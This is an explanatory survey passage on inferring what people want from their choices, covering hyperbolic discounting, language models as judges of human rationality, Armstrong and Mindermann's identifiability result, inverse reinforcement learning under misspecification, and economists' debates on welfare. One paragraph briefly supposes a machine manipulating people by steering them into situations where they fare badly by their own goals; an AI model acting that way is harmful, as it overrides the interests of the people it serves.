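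The onlookers did not expect others to always pick the most valuable sweets. They may still have thought that others had good reasons for their choices, as Rust assumed Zurcher did. Jern and colleagues mention calories and a wish for variety as possible reasons. They also suspect that nobody would expect a person to choose at random between $10 and $20, so how much noise onlookers expect probably depends on the choice.

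*The Child as Econometrician* (2014) explains young children's guesses about other people's tastes with a similar model, in which people pick whatever they like best. Adults also use evidence beyond the choice itself. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) found that onlookers could work out how others like to share money or other benefits just from how fast they decided.

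### Lunch at the doughnut shop

Noise can't explain every poor choice. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes Alice, who takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Another branch of the same chain was closer to where she started.

An observer who assumes that Alice is perfectly rational can only explain her route as random error. If she wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer branch, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

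Evans and colleagues suggest that Alice, like the person at the gym, discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + k × d). Suppose k is 1, and Alice values a doughnut at 4 and lunch at the café at 10. From her starting point, the nearer doughnut branch is two steps away, the branch on her route is three and the café is five.

| | Value at the start | Value at the door of the doughnut shop |
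|---|---|---|
| Doughnut from the nearer branch | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 | At most 2 |
| Doughnut from the shop on her route | 4/4 = 1 | 4 |
| Lunch at the café | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 |

Alice sets out for the café because she prefers it at the start, but at the door she prefers the doughnut. Her preference could not reverse this way if she had a constant discount factor γ, because walking three steps would then raise the values of the café and the doughnut by the same proportion, leaving their order unchanged.

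Alice is naive, because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth has the same tastes and the same discounting but is sophisticated, so she knows she would stop for a doughnut on the direct route. A detour of six steps avoids the shop and makes lunch at the café worth 10/7, or about 1.43. That is more than the nearer doughnut is worth, so she takes the detour. If there were no detour, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut branch.

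The formulas for the two women differ in one place. Both choose by the noisy-rational formula, with each action valued at

EU(s, a, d) = u(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here a′ is the action that follows a, and the delay d is 0 when the person actually chooses. A naive person predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, as if they will still weigh everything from today's point of view. A sophisticated person predicts it using a delay of 0, as they will when they make that choice. If k is 0, there is no discounting and both formulas describe an ordinary noisy-rational person.

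An observer who knows that Alice is naive can infer from her lunch that she values the café two to three times as much as the doughnut she ate. If the café were worth less than 8 to her, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut branch, and if it were worth more than 12, she would have walked past the shop.

False beliefs would change this conclusion. If Alice didn't know that the nearer branch was open, she may simply like doughnuts. Beth's detour passes a noodle shop, and if it was closed, she may have set out for noodles and settled for the café. To allow for false beliefs, Evans and colleagues average expected utility over the situations the person thinks possible. They then infer preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together, which gives a probability for each combination of these.

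### How people explained the routes

Evans and colleagues showed the two routes to 120 participants. The participants had also seen the same person go to the café twice before, and they knew that this person had correct beliefs. The participants rated temptation as the best explanation for both routes.

Another 71 people saw a route without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and a taste for one particular shop more often than temptation. The model also scored these three kinds of explanation highest, with temptation below the other two. Temptation fits Alice's route only for a narrow range of café values, whereas ignorance of the nearer branch fits many values.

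In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone eat doughnuts on two trips and reach the café by a detour on a third. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The full model assigns a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, and 54% of the participants said the person preferred it.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks. With 50 people, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true split could easily be even. (The paper gives 7 points, which is about one standard error.) The two percentages also measure different things. If every participant had been 59% sure of the café and given their best guess, all of them would have chosen it. The experiment does show that many people don't just count how often someone picks each option.

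### Language models as onlookers

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five language models available in 2024, including GPT-4o, on predicting people's choices and on inferring people's preferences from their choices.

The prediction test used the 9,831 gambling problems from Peterson and colleagues' study. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning, its predictions were less accurate, but they also followed expected value much less closely, with a correlation of 0.28. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers came closer to people's actual choices.

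The instructions may have caused part of this result. They described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages calculating expected value. GPT-4o's reasoned predictions were also all-or-nothing, while the human data were shares of people, which made it easier for the model to match a rule that always picks one side. But when Liu and colleagues asked for percentages instead, the correlation between the model's predictions and the rule was still 0.85.

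Maximizing expected value is also a narrow standard of rationality, because a perfectly rational person may dislike risk. The results therefore show that these models underestimated people's caution, biases or mistakes, but not which of these.

To test inference, Liu and colleagues had the models compare Jern and colleagues' 47 choices two at a time. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated with the students' ranking at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. For shocks, its correlation with the average-utility model was lower, at 0.68.

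Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share a human tendency to see others as more rational than they are. They overstate the evidence when they say Jern and colleagues found that people treat others as almost perfectly rational. The correlation of 0.98 was with a noisy model, and the experiment with repeated choices counts against the idea that people assume others are perfectly rational. Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), whom Liu and colleagues cite, provide better support for a weaker claim, since they found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than those others really are. But Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the gambling choices, so we can't tell whether human onlookers would have made the same errors as GPT-4o.

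### A taste for Tenits

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, argue that language models infer preferences where there are none. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, which people "tend to treat differently". In one test, people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas and 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas. Anyone who cared only about the amount would have made the same choices, but the models then favoured Tenits in their own choices.

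The models' inference may have been better than Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude. Someone who takes 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas can't value a Tana at more than about 1.015 Tenits. This rules out nearly everyone who prefers Tanas and nobody who prefers Tenits. Since the models also had information that people treat the currencies differently, a preference for Tenits was the most likely explanation. The models are harder to defend for adopting that preference themselves after being told that the currencies were worth the same.

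### Newer models

Few of the 2025 and 2026 studies of newer models repeat Liu and colleagues' test. Most measure the models' own choices, which may differ from the choices they predict people will make.

Models that reason before answering often come close to maximising expected value in their own choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with people and found that reasoning models tended towards rational choice, while conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports that models were more rational when they reasoned first. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when the gamble's expected value was higher than a sure amount, and 3% of the time when it was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the gamble 84% and 11% of the time,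 respectively.

Language models do not purely maximise expected value. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much of a gamble's expected value models would give up to avoid the risk. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% when the gamble was worth $10 and about 15% when it was worth $10 million. For GPT 5.6 Sol, the share rose from zero to about 8%. A perfectly rational chooser with a suitable utility curve could show the same pattern.

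Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as language models became more advanced, their answers became more human-like in tasks about preferences and often more rational in tasks about beliefs.

Two studies suggest that better reasoning can make a language model worse at predicting people's judgements. In one, *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models and more than 450 people to judge how 121 unfamiliar board games would turn out. For the 78 games with a known best answer, o3's judgements explained 71% of the variation in those answers and GPT-5's explained 82%, compared with 62% for people. But GPT-5 matched people's judgements less well than o3 did, and was harder to get to imitate a beginner.

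The other study, *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), had models play ordinary computer users. Newer and larger models were not consistently better at this, and extended reasoning did not help GPT-5. The paper suggests that capable models may give answers that are too idealised or rational, but it doesn't establish that this explains the results.

Language models don't always treat people as perfectly rational. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If everyone works that out and guesses 33, the best guess is 22. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other follow this reasoning down to 0, but people usually stop after one or two steps. *LLMs Position Themselves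 as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) used this game and found that language models treat people as less rational than themselves.

A language model can also do just part of the inference. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines a language model with an explicit calculation like Evans and colleagues'. The combined system could infer that someone wanted Japanese food even when the Japanese restaurant was closed. *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* instead uses models to pick out the reasons people gave, in their own words, for their gambling choices. Those reasons predicted choices at least as well as prospect theory did.

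### When onlookers agree and are wrong

Alice and the people on Jern and colleagues' cards were hypothetical, so there were no true preferences to check the inferences against. A correlation of 0.98 or 0.97 therefore shows only that one onlooker agrees with another. In the canteen with the coffee in front, human onlookers and a language model might all conclude that a customer loves coffee when the customer is just taking the nearest cup.

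Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard because they assumed people are good at inferring what others want in simple, familiar situations. They also called for other standards, since the aim is to help people in situations where human judgement may be poor.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a standard that doesn't depend on human judgement. They simulated 624 travellers with known preferences about a flight's price, length, departure time and number of stops. An assistant saw a traveller make five choices, each among three flights, and then had to predict the traveller's choices among new flights. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

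| Assistant | Correct after five choices |
|---|---|
| Exact use of Bayes' rule | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% |
| People | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% |

People saw only 48 of the travellers. The language models are old, but the human score is still informative because a program that agreed perfectly with these people would have been wrong roughly half the time, even though the choices contained enough information for it to be right four times in five.

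Qiu and colleagues also trained smaller models to copy either the exact assistant's guesses or the travellers' true choices. Gemma reached 76% accuracy when trained on the guesses, even though they were often wrong in the early rounds, and 61% when trained on the true choices. It probably learned from the guesses how much weight to give limited evidence.

The exact assistant did so well partly because it correctly assumed that each traveller always took the flight they liked best. If they had chosen flights the way Alice chose lunch, the same calculation could have assigned high probability to the wrong preferences.

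## Whether behaviour alone can show how rational a person is

Qiu and colleagues' exact assistant was built on the correct assumption that its travellers always chose well. An observer of real people has to infer both what someone wants and how well they pursue it from the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour can separate the two.

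They treat a person as a reward plus a planner, and the planner can have any mixture of skill and bias. They also assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

### Three explanations for always taking tea

Suppose someone takes tea whenever they can have tea or coffee. Here are three explanations.

| | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
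| Self-saboteur | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Automaton | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are |

The tea lover is perfectly rational and the self-saboteur is as irrational as possible, while the automaton has nothing to gain or lose. A friend who wants to help should pour tea for the tea lover and coffee for the self-saboteur. But all three behave identically, so the friend can't tell them apart.

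An automaton that always takes tea would still take it if its reward favoured coffee, because its planner ignores the reward. For any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

Offering the person cocoa or moving the cups doesn't show how rational they are. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner minimise reward instead of maximising it, the person behaves the same way in every situation. The noisy-rational formula has the same symmetry. A person with β = 1 who likes tea better by 0.85 takes tea seven times in ten, and so does a person with β = −1 who likes coffee better by 0.85. Watching someone in several environments can remove other ambiguities in their rewards, but only if the observer already knows how they plan.

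Armstrong and Mindermann also adapt an earlier result to show how much a helper could lose. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1. A helper who always pours tea loses 2 units if the person hates tea and loves coffee, while one who flips a coin to choose the drink loses at most 1 unit on average. Without assumptions about the planner, no strategy guarantees a smaller average loss, so the helper might as well ignore the person's behaviour.

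*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, points out that if two theories of physics always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one a physicist uses. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or imitate the tea drinker can use any theory that predicts the same behaviour, though the difference matters to the friend with the teapot. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also notes that an inferred reward needn't match the person's real aims if the goal is imitation.

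It also matters for deciding whether someone has been manipulated. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine overrides a person's preferences when it puts them in situations where they do badly by their own reward. If people buy a product after seeing an advert, the sales figures alone can't show whether the advert told them about something they wanted or made them choose badly.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

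The self-saboteur is an absurd explanation, and people usually reject such explanations because simpler ones are available. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether the self-saboteur can be rejected for the same reason. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

An explanation of someone's behaviour consists of a planner and a reward. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. But a few extra lines are enough to turn that description into an absurd explanation. One such explanation treats the person as an automaton that simply carries out the described behaviour, with a reward that is always zero. Another gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything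 else, which makes them perfectly rational by definition.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest description of a person's behaviour takes a million bits and each of these conversions takes at most 100. Every explanation then needs at least 999,900 bits, and the automaton needs at most 1,000,100, so a sensible explanation can be at most 200 bits shorter than the automaton.

Armstrong and Mindermann expect the sensible explanation to be much longer, because it must also record which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of their preferences would have to include how much this raised or lowered each offer, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Under the usual way of favouring simplicity, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability,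 so even a thousand extra bits would make the sensible explanation practically impossible.

The argument relies on assumptions about complexity. Program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which the conversions are short. They are short in ordinary programming languages, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

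The choice of language matters most for the self-saboteur. If reversing the signs takes ten more bits, the self-saboteur is about a thousand times less probable than the tea lover. But in a language where finding the lowest number is easier than finding the highest, the self-saboteur could be more probable, so neither result is evidence about the person.

The claim that sensible explanations are long is a conjecture. If there were a short rule for inferring what people want from what they do, the sensible explanation would be almost as simple as the automaton. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that such a rule exists, because human judgements of rationality vary so much. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem and sometimes changed their minds. They also regard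 people's very long and unsuccessful search for such a rule as suggestive, but not as proof.

Other measures of complexity don't seem to solve the problem. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the automaton, because it runs about as fast as the behaviour it copies. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three tea drinkers, but it would still allow someone who is an automaton in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the other half.

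### What the observer could assume instead

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" that behaviour can't supply. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They don't think the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others went wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

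Shah and colleagues started from the simplest assumption, that people are close to rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of that work "a promising first try". But an observer who allows only small departures from rationality will mistake a large, consistent error for a preference.

Shah and colleagues also learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, but this works only if people plan the same way in other tasks. If someone pursued rewards in the laboratory but sabotaged themselves at home, researchers could not tell from the laboratory data.

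Asking people which of their choices were mistakes, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, is still observing behaviour, and a thorough self-saboteur would give misleading answers. To rely on the answers, the observer has to assume that people's considered statements are better evidence of what they want than their choices are. Even if we accept that, people's judgements about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

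An observer might also look at how the person reached the decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a hand that only an unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. If we could read the program that Alice's brain runs, we might see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob. But we would still need to know what each part of the program stood for, which is hard to establish for a computer and much harder for a brain.

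Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming resource rationality, the idea that people's mistakes come from using limited time and thought sensibly. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. An observer who assumes this can give more weight to choices that people thought about for longer. The assumption also makes the self-saboteur a less plausible explanation, because the self-saboteur puts as much thought into getting the worst result as the tea lover puts into getting the best.

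The automaton is harder to exclude this way, since someone who wants nothing has no reason to think hard, and taking tea out of habit requires little thought. Only signs of effort would count against it. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered resource rationality and thought it extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that explaining biases as efficient in our ancestors' surroundings assumes that people want roughly what evolution favoured. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal doesn't depend on that, but it does assume that people's thinking serves their aims, which behaviour alone can't establish either.

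### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Any model of how people plan that the observer chooses will be at least slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies which errors are harmless under two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have exactly the same best behaviour as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

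| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best behaviour right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Noisy-rational | Any person who sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |

The noisy-rational model is therefore much safer for finding out what someone likes best than for finding out how strongly they like it. Suppose a person has a rule of thumb: they take their favourite drink 60% of the time, their second choice 30% and their third 10%, however large the gaps between them. They like tea best, then coffee, then water. An observer who assumes noisy rationality gets the order right. But the observer will also conclude that coffee is

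ln(0.3/0.1) / ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 0.61

of the way from water to tea. If the true figure is 0.95, the observer will wrongly accept, on the person's behalf, an 80% chance of tea and a 20% chance of water in place of a guaranteed coffee.

The result for the perfectly rational model is less serious than it sounds. If someone likes tea and coffee equally but always takes tea out of habit, an observer who assumes that a rational person would sometimes choose each of the best options will infer that tea is better. By the paper's standard this is a failure, because the best behaviour under the inferred preferences is not exactly the same as under the true ones, but nobody is worse off if a machine then pours tea. Such mild failures are compatible with Shah and colleagues' finding that assuming a person acts optimally often recovered most of the reward.

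Potential shaping explains why both models fail when the discount factor is wrong. In the flat with a hall and a kitchen, suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.9 and infers a reward that includes an arbitrary bonus of 1,000 for the kitchen. With γ = 0.9 the bonus has no effect, because the person gains 900 on entering and loses 1,000 one step later, which is discounted to 900. But if the true γ is 0.89, the later loss is discounted to 890, which leaves a gain of 10 for every step that ends in the kitchen. A machine that used this reward with the true γ would stay in the kitchen even if the person slightly preferred the hall.

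A large enough bonus produces the same result however small the error in γ. Few observers would choose a reward with such a bonus, though, and the paper acknowledges that its negative results may disappear when the observer can rule out some rewards in advance. The observer can do this safely only by knowing that the true reward isn't among those ruled out.

### How far a small error can mislead

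*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* reaches a different conclusion about small errors than Hong and colleagues do, partly because the two papers measure the distance between rewards differently. If β is 1, a person who values tea 0.001 more than coffee takes tea 50.025% of the time, and a person who values coffee 0.001 more than tea takes tea 49.975% of the time. A tiny error in the model, or a small sample, could easily make the observer confuse these two people.

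The first paper's measure depends only on how a reward ranks behaviour, so the two rewards count as complete opposites. The paper proves that this kind of confusion affects every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between the numbers, which is tiny here. The first paper correctly objects that doubling a reward moves it far by their measure without changing any ranking. But someone who gets the wrong drink in this example loses only 0.001, so the theorem makes some harmless mistakes look disastrous.

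Hong and colleagues' encouraging result bounds the expected squared error in the inferred reward by

(2/c) × the difference between the person's behaviour and the model's

KL divergence measures the difference in behaviour by comparing two sets of probabilities, and is zero when they match. The number c is the fit's minimum downward curvature around its peak. A small error in the model can't move a sharp peak far. For a noisy choice between two drinks with β = 1, the curvature is the probability of taking tea multiplied by the probability of taking coffee. If the gap in utility is at most 1, c is about 0.2 and the multiplier 2/c is about 10. If the gap can be as large as 5, the multiplier is about 300. The guarantee therefore gets weaker as people come closer to choosing perfectly.

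They also bound the difference in behaviour that a wrong discount factor can cause. For four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 7.3. This is too loose to be reassuring, since a model that gave each action a 25% chance could never be further than ln(4), about 1.4, from anyone's behaviour.

Their experiments are more reassuring than this bound. On grids containing lava, a goal of unknown value and a nearer reward worth 1, the error in the goal's inferred value rose gradually as the simulated person became more short-sighted or more overconfident. But the observer had to infer only that value. They also assume that the data identify one reward, which excludes the arbitrary bonuses that led to the worst results in the other papers.

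### Demonstrators who fall short or are still learning

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the observer needs only a limit on how much each person loses through mistakes, not a model of how they make them. The method keeps every reward under which each person's losses stay within their limit.

Suppose the rewards for tea and coffee add up to 1, and someone who takes tea seven times in ten loses at most 0.1 per choice on average. If coffee is better by g, they lose 0.7 × g on average, so g is at most 0.14. If tea is better by g, they lose 0.3 × g, so g is at most 0.33. A second person has the same tastes and the same limit on average loss, but takes tea only once in ten times. If tea is better by g, this person loses 0.9 × g, so g is at most 0.11. Together, the two people's choices show that the drinks are nearly equally good, even though neither person's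 choices look especially consistent.

The paper gives two guarantees. The first is that if an average of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal and their limits are small, optimal behaviour is nearly optimal under every reward that remains. The second holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, but every seriously wrong reward must push some demonstrator over their limit. This requires that the demonstrators vary enough and that their limits are close to their true losses.

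In one test, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, but each knew about only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, optimal behaviour's shortfall under the inferred reward dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. A method based on noisy rationality improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the routes most demonstrators took as the ones they wanted. In another test, five simulated demonstrators could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. A small language model trained on their answers ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, while the noisy-rational method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

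If the observer sets a limit too low, the method may discard the true reward, and if all the limits are very high, it can no longer rule out the self-saboteur. When nobody knows the limits, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results. A reward that makes everything equally good stays within every limit, so the observer also needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. The paper picks the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be poor.

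*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* instead models people as improving over time, like someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that they love thrillers. One of its models assumes "no regret", which means the person's average loss shrinks towards zero as they make more choices. An observer can then predict that the person's favourite is whatever they chose last. When there is only one situation to learn about, an observer who follows these predictions loses at most 1 unit more in total than the person does. If the person loses no more than 100 units over 10,000 choices, the observer loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice.

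The observer can't learn how strongly the person prefers the favourite, though. The paper proves that for every method of inferring the rewards, there is some no-regret learner for whom the average error never shrinks to zero. Like a perfectly rational chooser, someone who ends up always taking the best option stops revealing the gaps between the rewards. The paper also models a person who keeps choosing noisily while their estimates of the rewards improve. An observer who knows β and the sum of the rewards can recover the gaps by counting how often this person chooses each option. The paper leaves open whether similar guarantees hold for this learner under the paper's other measures of success.

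The guarantees in both papers depend on assuming that the person loses little through their choices, either from the start or eventually. Without specifying a planner, this rules out people who sabotage themselves, but it is still an assumption about how rational people are.

### Declining the last apple

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen questioned whether choices express preferences. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he described a dinner guest who would like an apple but leaves it because it is the last one in the bowl. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one.

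| Bowl | Guest's choice |
|---|---|
| One apple | Nothing |
| Two apples | An apple |

The guest's choices break the menu rule that many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants corrected their own choices to follow. Under that rule, adding a second apple shouldn't make someone switch from taking nothing to taking the first apple. Yet the guest has made no mistake and knows what they want. They want an apple, but they also want to be polite, and taking one is polite only when another remains.

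In another of Sen's examples, a person would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The longer menu changes what the guest knows about the host.

An economist can reply that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, which makes the guest's choices consistent. That is reasonable, but the economist has to know about table manners to describe the options this way.

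Sen had made a more basic objection in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. Two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this was unfair and says he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, since he got the small one.

The boy who complains would have taken the small apple, but he doesn't seem pleased to have it. Sen distinguished sympathy, where another person's happiness makes us happier, from commitment, where we do something although we expect to be worse off for it. If the boy would have taken the small apple out of commitment, his choice would have shown what he thought he ought to do, not what was best for him. An observer who concluded that he prefers small apples could predict his choices but would be a poor judge of what to give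 him.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related criticism of preference models in AI. They argue that a preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons, such as helpfulness, honesty or health, that people use to construct their preferences. Someone who knows why the guest left the last apple can predict what will happen when the host brings more fruit, but knowing only that the guest preferred nothing to an apple isn't enough.

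They also point out that the usual reward functions, which add up a reward for each moment, have trouble representing wishes that extend over time, such as keeping a promise. A utility function over whole histories can represent them, but it can also represent almost anything else. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, one such function gives that exact sequence a utility of 1 and every other sequence 0. Under that function, the shopper is perfectly rational, but an observer has learned nothing about whether they like apples.

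Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps: people judge the options by each of their values, weigh those judgements against one another where they can, and then choose. This would describe the dinner guest better than a single ranking does. But an observer would have more hidden quantities to infer, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may not reveal them. They suggest that language models could help, because these models have learned from human writing how people use words such as "helpful".

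### Is there a rational self underneath?

Economists who correct for people's mistakes usually try to recover the preferences a person would act on if they reasoned properly. In a 2016 paper, *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They find no good psychological evidence for such an agent.

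"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" discusses a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. Suppose a customer reasons perfectly, knows everything relevant about cake and fruit, and has no trouble with self-control. This customer might still want cake more when it is at the front. Since their reasoning contains no error, removing errors doesn't reveal whether they really prefer cake or fruit, and there may be no answer.

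This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which assumes that the person has a reward and shows that an observer can't identify it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden say we shouldn't assume that the person has a stable set of preferences.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. Some cases support him, such as that of someone who pours coffee because they wrongly think the teapot is empty. We can say what they would have done with the right information, and they would probably agree. In the cafeteria, however, nobody has told the customer anything false, so there is no obvious error to correct. The case for purifying preferences is much stronger for false beliefs than for the effects of presentation.

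### Ranking options without finding the true preference

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare without deciding which preferences are the real ones. They describe each choice by the menu of options and by ancillary conditions, which are circumstances such as how the options are presented. They call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

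Suppose a cafeteria customer takes coffee when coffee is in front and tea when tea is in front, but never takes water when either is available. The method ranks tea and coffee above water, and neither above the other. It doesn't require knowing what the customer would want if position had no effect.

The rankings can't be circular, because if tea ranked above coffee, coffee above water and water above tea, the person could never choose anything from a menu of all three. In the special case of a perfectly rational person, whose choices are consistent in all circumstances, the method gives the same strict ranking as ordinary revealed preference.

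The disadvantage is that the more circumstances affect people's choices, the fewer options the method can rank. For example, if the number of apples counts as a circumstance, the method can't rank the dinner guest's options of taking an apple and taking nothing. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road without seeing the traffic coming from the right because they looked left, not because they wanted to be run over.

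Bernheim and Rangel avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by making choice the standard of welfare, so they don't have to infer a hidden reward. But deciding which choices to discard requires the same kind of outside judgement as deciding what counts as an error. Their method also can't detect a bias that appears in all circumstances, so it would count a self-saboteur who always takes tea as better off with tea.

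### Economics without the mind

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the traditional approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). In their view, economists use "utility" to describe choices, not what happens in the brain or what makes people happy. In standard economics, saying that someone is better off with tea than coffee means that they would choose tea. Evidence about feelings or brain activity therefore can't refute an economic model, although evidence about choices can.

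On this view, the tea lover, the self-saboteur and the automaton are the same economic agent, so the question of which one is choosing doesn't arise. Economists also don't need to find a rational self underneath the behaviour. Gul and Pesendorfer think economists should explain how institutions work and leave improving people's goals to others, such as therapists.

They also showed that economists can study temptation using choices alone. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, published in 2001, they looked at how people choose the menus they will later choose from. If A is a menu, its value is

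W(A) = max over x in A of { u(x) + v(x) } − max over y in A of v(y)

where u measures how much the person would like an option if they could commit to it in advance, and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose a salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 2 and v = 2.

| Menu | Later choice | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 5 |
| Salad and burger | Salad | 3 |
| Burger only | Burger | 2 |

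This person eats the salad whether or not the burger is available, so their lunches show no sign of temptation. But they would rather go to a restaurant that doesn't serve burgers, because resisting one lowers their utility by 2 units. An observer could infer the temptation from the meal and the choice of restaurant together, but not from the meal alone.

An observer who looks at the right choices can therefore learn some facts that seem psychological. But interpreting the choice of restaurant as a wish to avoid temptation still assumes that the person is trying to get what they want. They would go to the same restaurant if the value of every menu had the opposite sign and they picked the menu they liked least.

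Gul and Pesendorfer can ignore that possibility when forecasting, because both explanations predict the same choices. Their definition of welfare is less useful to someone advising Alice outside the doughnut shop. She would choose the café from a distance and the doughnut at the door, and calling each choice her preference at that moment does not settle which preference a friend should help her act on.
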